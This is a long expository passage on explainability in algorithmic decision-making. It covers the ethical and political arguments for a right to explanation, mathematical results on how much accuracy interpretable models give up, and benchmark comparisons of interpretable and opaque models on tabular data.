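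Durán and Jongsma answer that the patient mostly needs to hear about treatments. Someone who would rather avoid pain than live longer needs to know the options, the risks and the side effects. A system that names only one treatment restricts the patient's choice even if its code is readable, while an opaque system that ranks several may not. This seems a good answer as long as a doctor still discusses the options with the patient. Blackman and Veerapen object that many arguments for explanations rest on the unstated assumption that the AI decides alone.

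Giorgetti and colleagues consider letting patients choose between an accurate opaque system and a less accurate one they could understand. They doubt that this would be an informed choice until the scientific community has validated such systems, because the patient would be weighing an explanation against an accuracy figure that nobody has properly established.

The case for reasons is stronger when one person's result is wrong. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. Rudin considers the case where staff mistype 1% of them. If the errors were independent, about 73% of forms would contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% for a rule that used three facts. With the simple rule, a defendant could find the wrong entry and work out whether it changed the result.

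Defendants could do much of this with COMPAS too, if they could see their entries and have someone rerun the program. Facts that a model leaves out are harder to allow for. The COMPAS score doesn't account for how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who does know still has to guess how far to adjust the score.

Explanations of individual predictions can also reveal a general fault in a model. Cinà and colleagues note that if an explanation lists an alarming blood test result as a reason for a low risk score, the doctor can reject the prediction and report the problem. This helps only if the explanation is faithful to the model and the doctor notices the error.

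### One standard for people and machines

Perhaps critics of opaque AI expect too much. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019), the evidence is that much human decision-making has transparency problems of its own. A doctor may say she admitted a patient because of his oxygen level when she was really swayed by how ill he looked. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, a reply, sets out the reasoning like this:

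1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake.

Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reject a single standard and argue that some situations justify a higher one for algorithms. Scale is one plausible reason. A doctor's odd habit affects her own patients, while a design choice at the company behind COMPAS can affect defendants in many courts. But it is easier to test one program on 10,000 past cases than to test 500 judges.

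There is also a reply to the first premise. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, points out that organisations can explain decisions without knowing what anyone was thinking. They can say which procedure they followed, what evidence they used, who had the authority to decide, and whether they treated similar cases alike. A court can publish all this even if the judge's motives are unclear, and an agency that uses an algorithm could do the same. The comparison with people is therefore a good reason not to demand a complete account of a model's inner workings, but it does not justify keeping this other information secret.

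### Reasons owed by the powerful

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a computer model to help decide which teachers to fire. It was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers could not find anyone to explain their results. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from this case and argues:

1. People have a strong interest in being able to influence the rules they live under, adapt to them and challenge mistakes. She calls this informed self-advocacy.
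2. Institutions that have power over people who can't avoid them are fair and legitimate only if people can do these things.
3. People can't do them without explanations, and explanations come at a tolerable cost.
4. So people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

She gives an example of why a little evidence may not be enough. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for several low-skilled jobs after taking personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a federal complaint. Most applicants who learned only their colour would not have known they had grounds to complain.

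The claim about cost is more doubtful. Vredenburgh would let institutions decide with a complex model and explain its decisions through simpler rules that roughly match it. Rudin warns against this. If the rules match 90% of decisions, one applicant in ten gets an explanation that does not fit their case and may appeal on the wrong grounds. If the rules match almost every decision, the institution could often use them instead of the model. *No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming philosophy article, argues that in most cases no such right exists.

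Lazar argues that those who govern owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person affected. Governing power is legitimate only if the right people use it in the right way, and citizens must be able to establish that they do. If a secret or incomprehensible system prevents this, those who govern with it owe the public an explanation. It should cover which rules and data the system uses, who is responsible, and whether a trivial change in the input would reverse the outcome, but Lazar doesn't ask for a technical account of a neural network. Officials can give sensitive details to elected representatives in private.

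Both philosophers discuss Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which sent people demands to repay welfare benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months and nothing for the next six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, and so to have claimed too much while out of work. Publishing the method lets anyone see the mistake. But the calculation was simple and often gave wrong results, so a test of accuracy would also have given grounds to reject the scheme. The example therefore can't show whether reasons matter when a system gets everything right.

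Lazar imagines a case that comes closer. A town uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, but does so in secret and keeps no record. Even if the draw was fair, when a constable orders a resident to pick up litter, the resident cannot tell whether the constable is genuine. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

### An accurate count and an accurate diagnosis

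Suppose an opaque machine counts 20,000 votes and correctly reports that one candidate won by 40 votes. It keeps no paper record, so nobody can check the result. Suppose also that an opaque model correctly reports that a patient has early bowel cancer but gives no explanation.

The patient can protect herself by having a biopsy to confirm the cancer or by refusing treatment, and doctors can look up how often the model was right for earlier patients. Lazar accepts that someone in her position might reasonably prefer an accurate model that gives no explanation to a less accurate one that does. He gives three reasons: researchers can verify medical tools in trials, patients in a well-run health system have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to get better.

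The losing candidate's supporters have much less evidence. They can't reconstruct the result by asking people how they voted, because the ballot is secret. Officials may have tested the machine beforehand, but someone with a motive could have altered it since. Even a very low average error rate would not reassure them. One error in 1,000 votes means 20 wrong votes, and if all 20 moved from the loser to the winner, they would account for the whole margin of 40.

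Lazar's principle implies that this count does not give the winner proper authority, even though it is correct. Germany's constitutional court took a weaker position, ruling against the use of uncheckable voting computers but letting the election result stand. Someone who thinks power is justified purely by good results would reject Lazar's conclusion, since the right candidate took office. Lazar replies that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

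Paper ballots, though, would give the voters the check they lack without requiring an explanation. Public rulings are different because there is nothing to recount. Someone refused a disability benefit can check the decision only by learning which rule and which facts the official based it on.

Some medical decisions differ from the cancer diagnosis. Hospitals sometimes judge further treatment futile and withdraw life support against the family's wishes. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Texas allows this after a doctor has consulted an ethics committee. The patient can't simply refuse the decision, and the hospital may partly want to save money. A prediction that treatment will fail can also be self-fulfilling, because patients usually die once life support stops. All three of Lazar's reasons for tolerating opacity are therefore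 weak or missing in these cases, and hospitals that use AI in them owe families reasons closer to those a court owes a defendant.

Public information falls in between. A chatbot that gives the address of a polling station does not govern anyone, and the voter probably needs only a link to the official list. But a company that decides which sources millions of people see, or which political questions its chatbot refuses, has considerable power even if each answer matters little. Lazar thinks explanations are most urgent at this aggregate level. For a chatbot, that would mean publishing the rules for choosing sources and refusing questions.

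### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of these disputes depend on facts. If interpretable models predict as well as opaque ones, London's warning about harm to patients is much weaker, and Rudin's remedy sacrifices little accuracy. Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that specifying a model's purpose can sometimes resolve the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without any moral judgement, because one model offers both or is clearly the better source of knowledge. Testing whether explanations are faithful to the model can help assess Rudin's claim that users can't trust them, and experiments can show whether doctors given an explanation catch more errors or just feel more confident.

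Ghassemi and colleagues object to current methods, so better tools could resolve their objection. Zerilli and colleagues' first premise is also partly factual, since psychologists can measure how well people report their own reasons, but measurement cannot settle whether people and machines should meet the same standard.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose an opaque model would save two more lives per 10,000 patients than one whose mistakes patients could find and challenge. Surveys can show which model patients prefer, but someone still has to decide how much the ability to challenge a result is worth. The disagreement over the vote counter is even more purely about values, because the example assumes that the count is right.

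## Mathematical results on the accuracy cost of simple models

London and Rudin disagree partly about how much accuracy people lose by using an interpretable model. Mathematicians can answer part of this question without data, because simplifying a model has some effects whatever the model is for.

### Merging two groups of patients

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients in two groups of 500. In the first group 20% will get worse, and in the second 60% will. The hospital predicts that a patient will get worse if the risk is above 50%.

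A model that distinguishes between the two groups predicts that nobody in the first will get worse and that everybody in the second will. It is wrong about 100 patients in the first group and 200 in the second, so its accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is 70%. A simpler model that does not distinguish between them gives everyone the average risk of 40%, and therefore predicts that nobody will get worse. It is wrong about 100 patients in the first group and 300 in the second, so its accuracy is 60%.

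Now suppose the second group's risk is 40%. Both models predict that nobody will get worse, and both are right 70% of the time, so merging the groups does not reduce accuracy.

| Risk in the first group | Risk in the second group | Accuracy with separate groups | Accuracy with merged groups | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| 20% | 52% | 66% | 64% | 2 |
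| 20% | 40% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The individual estimates still get worse in the last row. The merged model gives everyone a risk of 30%, which is too high for half the patients and too low for the rest. Its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance, compared with 0.62 for the model that separates the groups. Simplifying the model loses no accuracy if the hospital only wants a yes or no at a 50% threshold, but it gives worse results if the hospital wants to tell patients their risk or rank them.

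### Simpler models and limited data

The hospital in this example knows the true risks, but real hospitals have to estimate them from records, which can favour the simpler model. Suppose the second group is rare, its true risk is 40%, and the hospital has seen only five such patients. There is about a 32% chance that three or more of the five got worse. In that case, a model that keeps the groups apart would predict that every future patient in the second group will get worse, and would be right for about 40% of them instead of 60%. The simpler model avoids this mistake by merging the second group with the much larger first group.

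Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, give a general account of this. They don't try to define interpretability. They take all the models a developer might use, and the subset that someone has judged interpretable, and compare what happens when the developer picks the model with the fewest training errors from each. In both cases the error on new patients has two parts:

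error on new patients = lowest error possible in the class + extra error from choosing with limited data

Restricting the choice to interpretable models can't reduce the first part, because the developer could already have chosen any of them. But it can reduce the second part, because a smaller class has fewer models that might fit the records by luck. Dziugaite and colleagues show that the second part is at most twice the largest gap in the class between a model's error on the records and its true error. Restricting the class can't increase that largest gap. With m records, the gap is at most roughly proportional to √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is.

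Suppose the best opaque model has an error of 30% and limited data adds 5 percentage points, while the best interpretable model has an error of 32% and limited data adds only 1. The total error is then 35% for the opaque model and 33% for the interpretable one. If the extra error follows the formula, 100 times as many records would cut it to a tenth, giving totals of 30.5% and 32.1%. The interpretable model is therefore more accurate for the small hospital and less accurate for the large one, solely because the hospitals have different numbers of records.

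The advantage of a simple class may also disappear when a flexible class contains a nearly perfect model. With m records, the extra error can then shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m, so the flexible class needs far fewer records to match the simple one.

An accurate and readable rule may exist but take too long to find. One example is a rule made of three alternatives, such as "over 70 and low oxygen, or confused and feverish, or a smoker with heart disease". Even if a rule of this form fits the records perfectly, no known method can reliably find one in a reasonable time when there are many variables, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Developers can efficiently find a formula that makes the same predictions if they accept one that is much longer.

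The framework requires someone to decide, without looking at the training records, which models count as interpretable. It doesn't cover a doctor who reads the finished model and rejects it because of an absurd rule about asthma.

### Many models that fit equally well

Requiring an interpretable model sacrifices little accuracy if at least one such model is nearly as accurate as the best model of any kind. There is some reason to expect this, because very different models often fit the same data about equally well, as the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) observed in *Statistical Modeling*. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a regression, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest, though they differ in which variables appear to matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and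 got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people tell very different stories about the same crime.

Breiman thought that the most accurate models generally had to be complex. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman's own observation that there can be many good models suggests otherwise, because some of them are likely to be simple.

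To make this precise, let F be a class of models and L(f) the error of model f on the training data. For a margin θ of zero or more, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ lowest error in F + θ }

With θ = 0.05, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within five percentage points of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class in this set.

The example of the two groups has four possible models, since each group can get a yes or a no. When the second group's risk is 60%, only the model that separates the groups is in the five-point Rashomon set, so the ratio is 1/4. When the risk is 52%, the model that predicts "no" for everyone is also in the set, so the ratio is 1/2. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) uses the same idea to define a trade-off as a case where none of the accurate models is interpretable.

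Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, worked out when a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. Their main theorem concerns a simple class inside a more complex one, and needs two conditions:

- If two models differ by a distance of δ, their errors differ by at most K × δ, where K is a fixed number.
- Every model in the complex class's Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance of δ.

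Under these conditions, the Rashomon set contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls of radius δ that fit inside it. A bigger set fits more balls, so it must contain more simple models. The theorem also limits the gap between these models' true and training errors, and the limit depends on how flexible the simple class is, not the complex one.

If the second condition holds, the simple model closest to the best complex one has an error at most K × δ higher, even if the Rashomon set is small. The condition fails in the example with risks of 20% and 60%, because no model that treats the two groups alike is close to the best one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check for the methods and data people use in practice.

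They also consider the case where the simple models are a random sample of all models. Suppose there are 100,000 models and 1% of them are nearly optimal. With 526 simple models, there is at least a 99% chance that the lowest training error among them is close to the lowest true error of all 100,000. If only 0.1% are nearly optimal, the same guarantee requires 5,156 simple models. The calculation shows why the size of the Rashomon set matters, but nobody picks interpretable models at random, and they could all fall outside that set.

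Developers can roughly estimate the size of the Rashomon set without calculating it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several quite different methods on the data, because similar results tend to go with a large set. The models in the 2015 pneumonia reanalysis had similar results, with all their AUCs within 0.02 of one another.

### Why noisy data favour simple models

Data are noisy when the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. In the earlier example of groups with risks of 20% and 60%, the two models have errors of 30% and 40%. If chance reversed the outcome for 30% of patients, the errors would become 42% and 46%, and the gap would shrink from ten points to four. In general, reversing each outcome with probability ρ multiplies every such gap by 1 − 2ρ, so more models fall within any given margin of the best.

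Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe another way noise leads to simple models. They prove that random reversals make a model's errors more variable, which weakens the guarantee that it will do as well on new cases as on the training data. A developer who checks the model on held-back data will see poor results and switch to a simpler class of models. In their tests on four datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell as they added noise. They also prove, under some assumptions, that a larger share of shallow trees than of deep ones is nearly optimal, and they found the same pattern in real datasets for trees and linear models.

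Semenova, Chen and colleagues reject the premise that opaque models are likely to be more accurate for decisions based on noisy data. Their proofs don't quite establish this. They say that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. Also, a class that is simpler by their definition might consist of trees with six levels instead of seven, which doctors could still find too big to follow.

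The true gap in accuracy also depends on the source of the noise. If the disease itself is unpredictable, the true gap is four points. But if clerks recorded 30% of the outcomes wrongly, the gap is four points when measured against the records, and the simpler model's error rate is still ten points higher when measured against what happened to the patients.

Rudin thinks noise explains why researchers have had such different experiences with simple models. When she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using dispatchers' notes and electrical records going back to the 1880s, no complex method did better than logistic regression. Object recognition has little noise, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Neural networks dominate such problems, and she accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for them. Predicting death within 30 days is probably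 more like predicting manhole fires, while finding a fracture on an X-ray is closer to object recognition.

Breiman's own results fit this explanation. Replacing a single decision tree with a random forest cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4% on a dataset of letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on one about diabetes. Rudin adds that Breiman's trees came from a 1984 program that used shortcuts to choose its questions, and that modern programs can search for the best small tree, so even the larger gap may overstate how much accuracy a simple model loses.

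Near-optimal models can also stay near-optimal when the patients change slightly. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that a model within ε/2 of the best on the old population is within ε of the best on the new one if the two populations differ by at most ε²/8 in Kullback–Leibler divergence (which is zero for identical populations). For ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.00125. If nothing else changed, raising the share of women from 50% to 52% would stay within the limit, but raising it to 55% would not. Sending asthmatics home instead of to intensive care could easily exceed the limit.

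### When a simpler rule is less fair

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. It studies rules for choosing among people, such as applicants for college places or loans. Each applicant has a true value, such as how well they would do at college, which depends on their features but not on which of two groups they belong to. One group is disadvantaged, meaning that its members make up a smaller share of applicants at higher values.

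In this model, a simple rule sorts applicants into cells by some of their features, ignoring the rest, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value. At least one cell must contain people with different values. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a better rule always exists, apart from cases where two averages happen to be exactly equal. For any number of places, the better rule does at least as well on both the average value of the people chosen and the share of them who are disadvantaged, and for some numbers of places it does strictly better on both.

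One of their examples, put in round numbers, is a college with 1,000 applicants, half of them disadvantaged. Only applicants who pass a test and write a good essay will do well. In the advantaged group, 450 pass the test and 360 of those write a good essay. In the disadvantaged group, 50 pass and 10 of those write a good essay. If the college ignores the essays and fills 100 places at random from the 500 who passed, it can expect 74 students who do well and 10 who are disadvantaged. If it first admits the 10 disadvantaged applicants with good essays, then fills the other 90 places at random from the rest who passed, it can expect about 76 who do well and 17 who are disadvantaged.

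Ignoring the essays also gives the college a reason to discriminate. Among those who passed the test, 80% of the advantaged applicants will do well but only 20% of the disadvantaged ones. A college that cares only about results would prefer advantaged applicants. If it read the essays, group membership would add no information. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this incentive to discriminate arises whenever a rule ignores group membership and merges people with different values.

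Their results and those on Rashomon sets can both be true of the same data. A model in the Rashomon set only has to come within a margin of the best, and the improvement they prove may be tiny. If the margin is two points, a simple model that could be improved by half a point can still be in the set. They also assume that the true values are known, so their better rule does not depend on the records of five earlier applicants.

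The two sets of results also measure different things. With group risks of 20% and 40%, merging the groups didn't reduce yes-or-no accuracy. But suppose the hospital has 500 beds for its 1,000 patients. Of the 300 patients who will get worse, it admits 150 if it fills the beds at random and 200 if it gives them to the higher-risk group. Average accuracy can also hide harm to a small group, as with the imagined dosing system that failed patients with a rare kidney disease. A simple model could fail the same patients and still be in a one-point Rashomon set, so showing that it is nearly as accurate as an opaque model doesn't show that it is fair.

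Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof counts against merging people who differ in ways that matter, but it doesn't show that readable models must be unfair. Anyone could read the improved college rule above, which only adds an instruction about whom to admit first. An additive model that gives each combination of risk factors its own score isn't a simple rule in their sense.

### An exact price for clustering

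Computer scientists have calculated how much simplicity can reduce performance in the worst case for one task, clustering. Clustering means sorting cases into groups without knowing any right answers, as a hospital might do to look for types of patient. In k-medians clustering there are k groups, each with a centre, and the aim is to make the total distance from the patients to their centres as small as possible. The distance between two patients is the sum of their differences on each feature, such as age and weight.

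The best clustering may have boundaries that depend on many features at once. An explainable clustering uses a decision tree with k end points, one for each group, and every question compares a single feature with a threshold, such as "is the patient over 60?". The price of explainability is the largest ratio, over all data sets, between the cost of the best such tree and the cost of the best clustering of any kind.

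Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, prove that this price is at most 1 + H(k−1), where

H(k−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k−1)

A method called Random Thresholds can turn any k-medians clustering into a decision tree. It picks random thresholds that separate the original centres until each centre has a region to itself. The expected total distance from the points to their assigned centres is at most 1 + H(k−1) times that of the original clustering, where k is the number of clusters and H(k−1) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k−1). This limit is 2.5 for three clusters, about 3.8 for ten and about 6.2 for a hundred.

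An example with one patient shows where the 2.5 comes from. Suppose her own centre is at distance 1, and two other centres are at distance 100, each differing from her on a separate feature. A random threshold is much more likely to separate her from a distant centre than from her own. The chance that she is separated from her own centre is 1/201 at the first cut and, if they are still together, 1/101 at the second, or about 1.5% in total. She then ends up with a centre at distance 100. Her expected distance is therefore about 0.985 × 1 + 0.0148 × 100, or 2.47, and it approaches 2.5 as the other centres move further away. The hard part was proving that no other arrangement of centres is worse.

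Gupta and colleagues construct data for which every explainable tree has a cost at least about ln k times the optimum when k is large. Since 1 + H(k−1) grows at the same rate, nobody can improve the general guarantee by much. For three clusters, though, 2.5 is an upper bound, and a better choice of thresholds might achieve a lower ratio.

The price of explainability depends heavily on how cost is defined. For k-means, which uses squared distances, it lies between roughly k and k ln ln k. *On the price of explainability for some clustering problems* (2021) shows that when the aim is to keep the clusters as far apart as possible, the worst-case price grows with the number of data points. The price also depends on which trees count as readable. *SpEx* (2025) describes earlier work in which more elaborate trees, which are arguably harder to explain, reproduce any k-means clustering at no extra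 cost.

The price of explainability may be much lower on real data than in the worst case. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) bounds the price for data from several overlapping populations, using properties of the data themselves. Its formula puts the price close to 1 if the tree rarely sends a case to the wrong centre. A price of 2.5 means that the total distance is 2.5 times as large, but a hospital can't work out from this how many more patients it would misdiagnose.

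### What the proofs leave open

Researchers still disagree about whether there is a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. According to *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), interpretable models have a basic disadvantage because they can represent fewer patterns than a model like a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. Barbiero (2026) argues in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that the trade-off results from how people design models. He built language models that satisfy his formal conditions for interpretability and perform as well as equivalent opaque ones.

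The papers may not mean the same thing by "interpretable". The physics paper is about models whose structure people can easily understand, whereas a language model could meet a set of formal conditions and still be far too large for a doctor to follow. Being able to represent fewer patterns also affects only the first part of the error in Dziugaite and colleagues' framework. This limit doesn't matter if the missing patterns aren't in the data, and it can help when records are scarce.

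Even when the conditions of a theorem hold, the guarantees are often too loose to resolve differences of a few percentage points. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove such a guarantee for any simple class that contains at least one nearly optimal model. With the 1,601 training patients of the 2005 pneumonia study, a million possible simple models and 95% confidence, the lowest training error among the simple models could be anywhere from 7.4 points below the lowest true error in the complex class to 3.1 points above it, plus whatever margin counts as nearly optimal. With 14,199 patients, the range is still 2.5 points below to 1 point above, plus the margin. To find out whether a particular hospital would lose one point of accuracy or four, someone has to build both kinds of model from its records and test them on other patients.

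## Accuracy comparisons between interpretable and opaque models

Researchers have compared interpretable and opaque models on hundreds of datasets. On tables of data, such as hospital records with one row per patient, good interpretable models usually come within a few percentage points of the best opaque ones. Results for medical images are more mixed. Interpretable language models have so far either performed much worse than opaque ones or needed much more computing power.

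### How interpretable models work

A scoring system gives points for a few facts and adds them up. Doctors use one called CURB-65 for pneumonia. A patient gets one point each for confusion, high urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and being 65 or older, and a total of 0 or 1 suggests that treatment at home may be safe. Anyone can add this up in their head, but the score ignores a lot of detail, such as the difference between a patient of 66 and one of 95, who both get one point for age.

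A decision tree makes a prediction using a series of yes-or-no questions, and a sparse tree uses only a few. Most programs build trees one question at a time, picking the question that best separates patients with different outcomes at that point. This method can miss good trees. Suppose a drug harms only women under 50 and men over 50, and the four combinations of sex and age group are equally common. Neither sex nor age predicts harm alone, so the program may start with an irrelevant question, even though a tree that used sex and then age would predict harm perfectly.

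Newer programs search for the best small tree as a whole. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared one of them, GOSDT, with other methods. GOSDT built much smaller trees than the ordinary method and was almost as accurate, but took up to 100 times as long to train.

An additive model has a separate curve for each variable. It looks up the patient's value on each curve and adds the results to a starting value:

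total = starting value + curve₁(age) + curve₂(breathing rate) + …

The total is on a scale called log-odds, which the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) converts into a probability. Here is the calculation for an invented pneumonia patient:

| Fact about the patient | Value from the curve | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | −3.0 |
| Age 72 | +0.9 | −2.1 |
| 32 breaths a minute | +0.7 | −1.4 |
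| Normal blood oxygen | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| History of asthma | −0.4 | −2.1 |

A total of −2.1 gives a risk of about 11%. The doctor can see that asthma lowered the risk, which should look wrong. If the developers change the asthma value from −0.4 to +0.3, the total becomes −1.4 and the risk rises to 20%. Predictions for patients without asthma stay the same.

The best-known additive model is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which was developed from the models in the 2015 pneumonia reanalysis. It builds its curves in many small steps, adjusting the curve for one variable at a time. It can also include pairs of variables, which people read from a grid instead of a curve. It can't capture patterns that depend on three or more variables together, which is one way it can lose accuracy. It can also become hard to read, since a model with 4,000 variables has 4,000 curves.

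### Early comparisons on tables of data

A chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped spread the idea that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It appeared in the agency's 2016 announcement of a research programme on explainable AI, and showed neural networks as the most accurate and least explainable models, and decision trees as the reverse. Rudin has pointed out that the chart was not based on any dataset and that neither axis had a measured scale.

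*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. Hand measured predictive power as the reduction in error compared with always guessing the most common answer. If guessing is wrong in 40% of cases and the best complex model in 10%, a simple model with 90% of the complex model's power is wrong in 13%, and whether that three-point difference matters depends on the use.

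Rudin's favourite example is a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Entrants had to build an opaque model to predict which borrowers would fall behind on a loan secured on their home, and then explain the model. Rudin's team found that neural networks and simpler methods differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, and entered an interpretable model instead. Unlike the DARPA chart, this is a real comparison, but it covers only one dataset. Loan repayment also depends on future illness and job loss, so this is one of the noisy problems where simple models tend to do well.

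In a 2019 systematic review, Christodoulou and colleagues collected 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning methods, such as random forests and neural networks, from 71 studies that predicted patients' diagnoses or outcomes. A comparison could be biased if, for example, one model used variables that the other didn't. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the other 137, machine learning did better, by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

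The review is good evidence that many reported gains came from unfair tests, but weaker evidence that flexible models offer no benefit in medicine. This is because the typical study had only about 1,250 patients, and small samples favour simple models.

A later comparison used 90 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The researchers limited each interpretable model to seven parts, such as rules or end points in a decision tree, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. They compared the best of these models with the best opaque one on F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The opaque model scored higher on 69% of the datasets.

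The accuracy gap was small for most datasets and very large for a few, while for a few others the small model was much more accurate. The average gap is therefore a poor guide to the gap any one hospital or bank would see.

The researchers also tried training small models to copy an opaque model's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. This improved the small models slightly on average, perhaps because the opaque model had smoothed out some of the noise.

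Two features of the design probably made the loss in accuracy look larger than it is. The researchers picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test data, which favoured the opaque models because there were more of them. They also left out additive models, which usually have more than seven parts. The study therefore measures the accuracy lost by using very small models, rather than interpretable models in general.

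### Additive models against the best opaque ones

Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 with a quantity to predict and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. They included no opaque models, so their results can't show whether interpretable models are less accurate than opaque ones, but they show that accuracy depends on which interpretable model is used. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) predicted quantities best, followed closely by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, while plain linear models came near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had only a slight advantage, and most other methods were hard to tell apart.

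They also tested the models on data unlike the training data, for example by leaving out the highest quarter of values during training and then testing on those. EBMs and symbolic regression stayed near the top of the ranking for predicting quantities, while decision trees dropped. This result matters for a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data.

For a comparison with opaque models, the best current source is TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets. It rates models with the Elo system from chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets, as *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give ratings for 99 entries as of October 2026. These are some of them, with settings tuned and several versions averaged for the three models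 marked with an asterisk:

| Model | Can people read it? | All 51 datasets | 38 with categories to predict | 13 with quantities to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LimiX-2 | No | 1,948 | 1,929 | 2,269 |
| CatBoost* | No | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,521 |
| EBM* | Mostly | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Random forest | No | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Linear model* | Yes | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

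CatBoost adds up the outputs of many decision trees and is a common choice in industry. By these ratings, it should beat the EBM on about 70% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98%. The EBM is closer to CatBoost when predicting categories than when predicting quantities. CatBoost should win about 89% of the time on quantities. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read than an average of several EBMs, has an overall rating of 1,220.

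Elo ratings count wins but not their margins, so a model that always wins narrowly can have a very high rating. TabArena's "improvability" score is more useful for judging how much accuracy is lost. It is the percentage by which the best model on each dataset reduces a given model's error, averaged over the datasets. It is 21% for the EBM, 17% for CatBoost and 4% for Kumo-Tabular. For yes-or-no outcomes, the benchmark defines error as 1 minus AUC, so reducing the error of an EBM with an AUC of 0.85 by 21% would raise its AUC to about 0.88. This difference is noticeable but much smaller than the 98% win rate suggests.

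The opaque models have also improved quickly. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark in June 2025, a tuned neural network called RealMLP had the highest rating. In the October 2026 ratings, RealMLP is 481 points behind Kumo-Tabular, which should now beat it on about 94% of datasets. An EBM that nearly matched the best opaque model of 2025 may therefore be clearly behind the best one today. Older studies mostly compared interpretable models with random forests and ordinary neural networks, so they may understate how much accuracy a hospital would now lose by choosing an interpretable model.

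### Foundation models with a readable last step

Most of the top models on TabArena are tabular foundation models. Developers train these models in advance, often on artificial tables. A user then gives the model a table of past patients with known outcomes and a new patient's details, and it predicts the new patient's outcome without further training. These models are as opaque as other large neural networks, so several groups have tried to make at least part of them readable.

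Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last step of a foundation model called TabICL. Their version, KernelICL, works like this:

1. The network turns each past patient and the new patient into a list of numbers.
2. A simple formula measures how similar the new patient's list is to each of the others.
3. The prediction is an average of the past patients' outcomes, giving more weight to the most similar ones.

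The simplest variant gives equal weight to a fixed number of past patients and no weight to the rest. If that number is five and two of the five got worse, the new patient's risk is 40%. A doctor can then look up those five patients.

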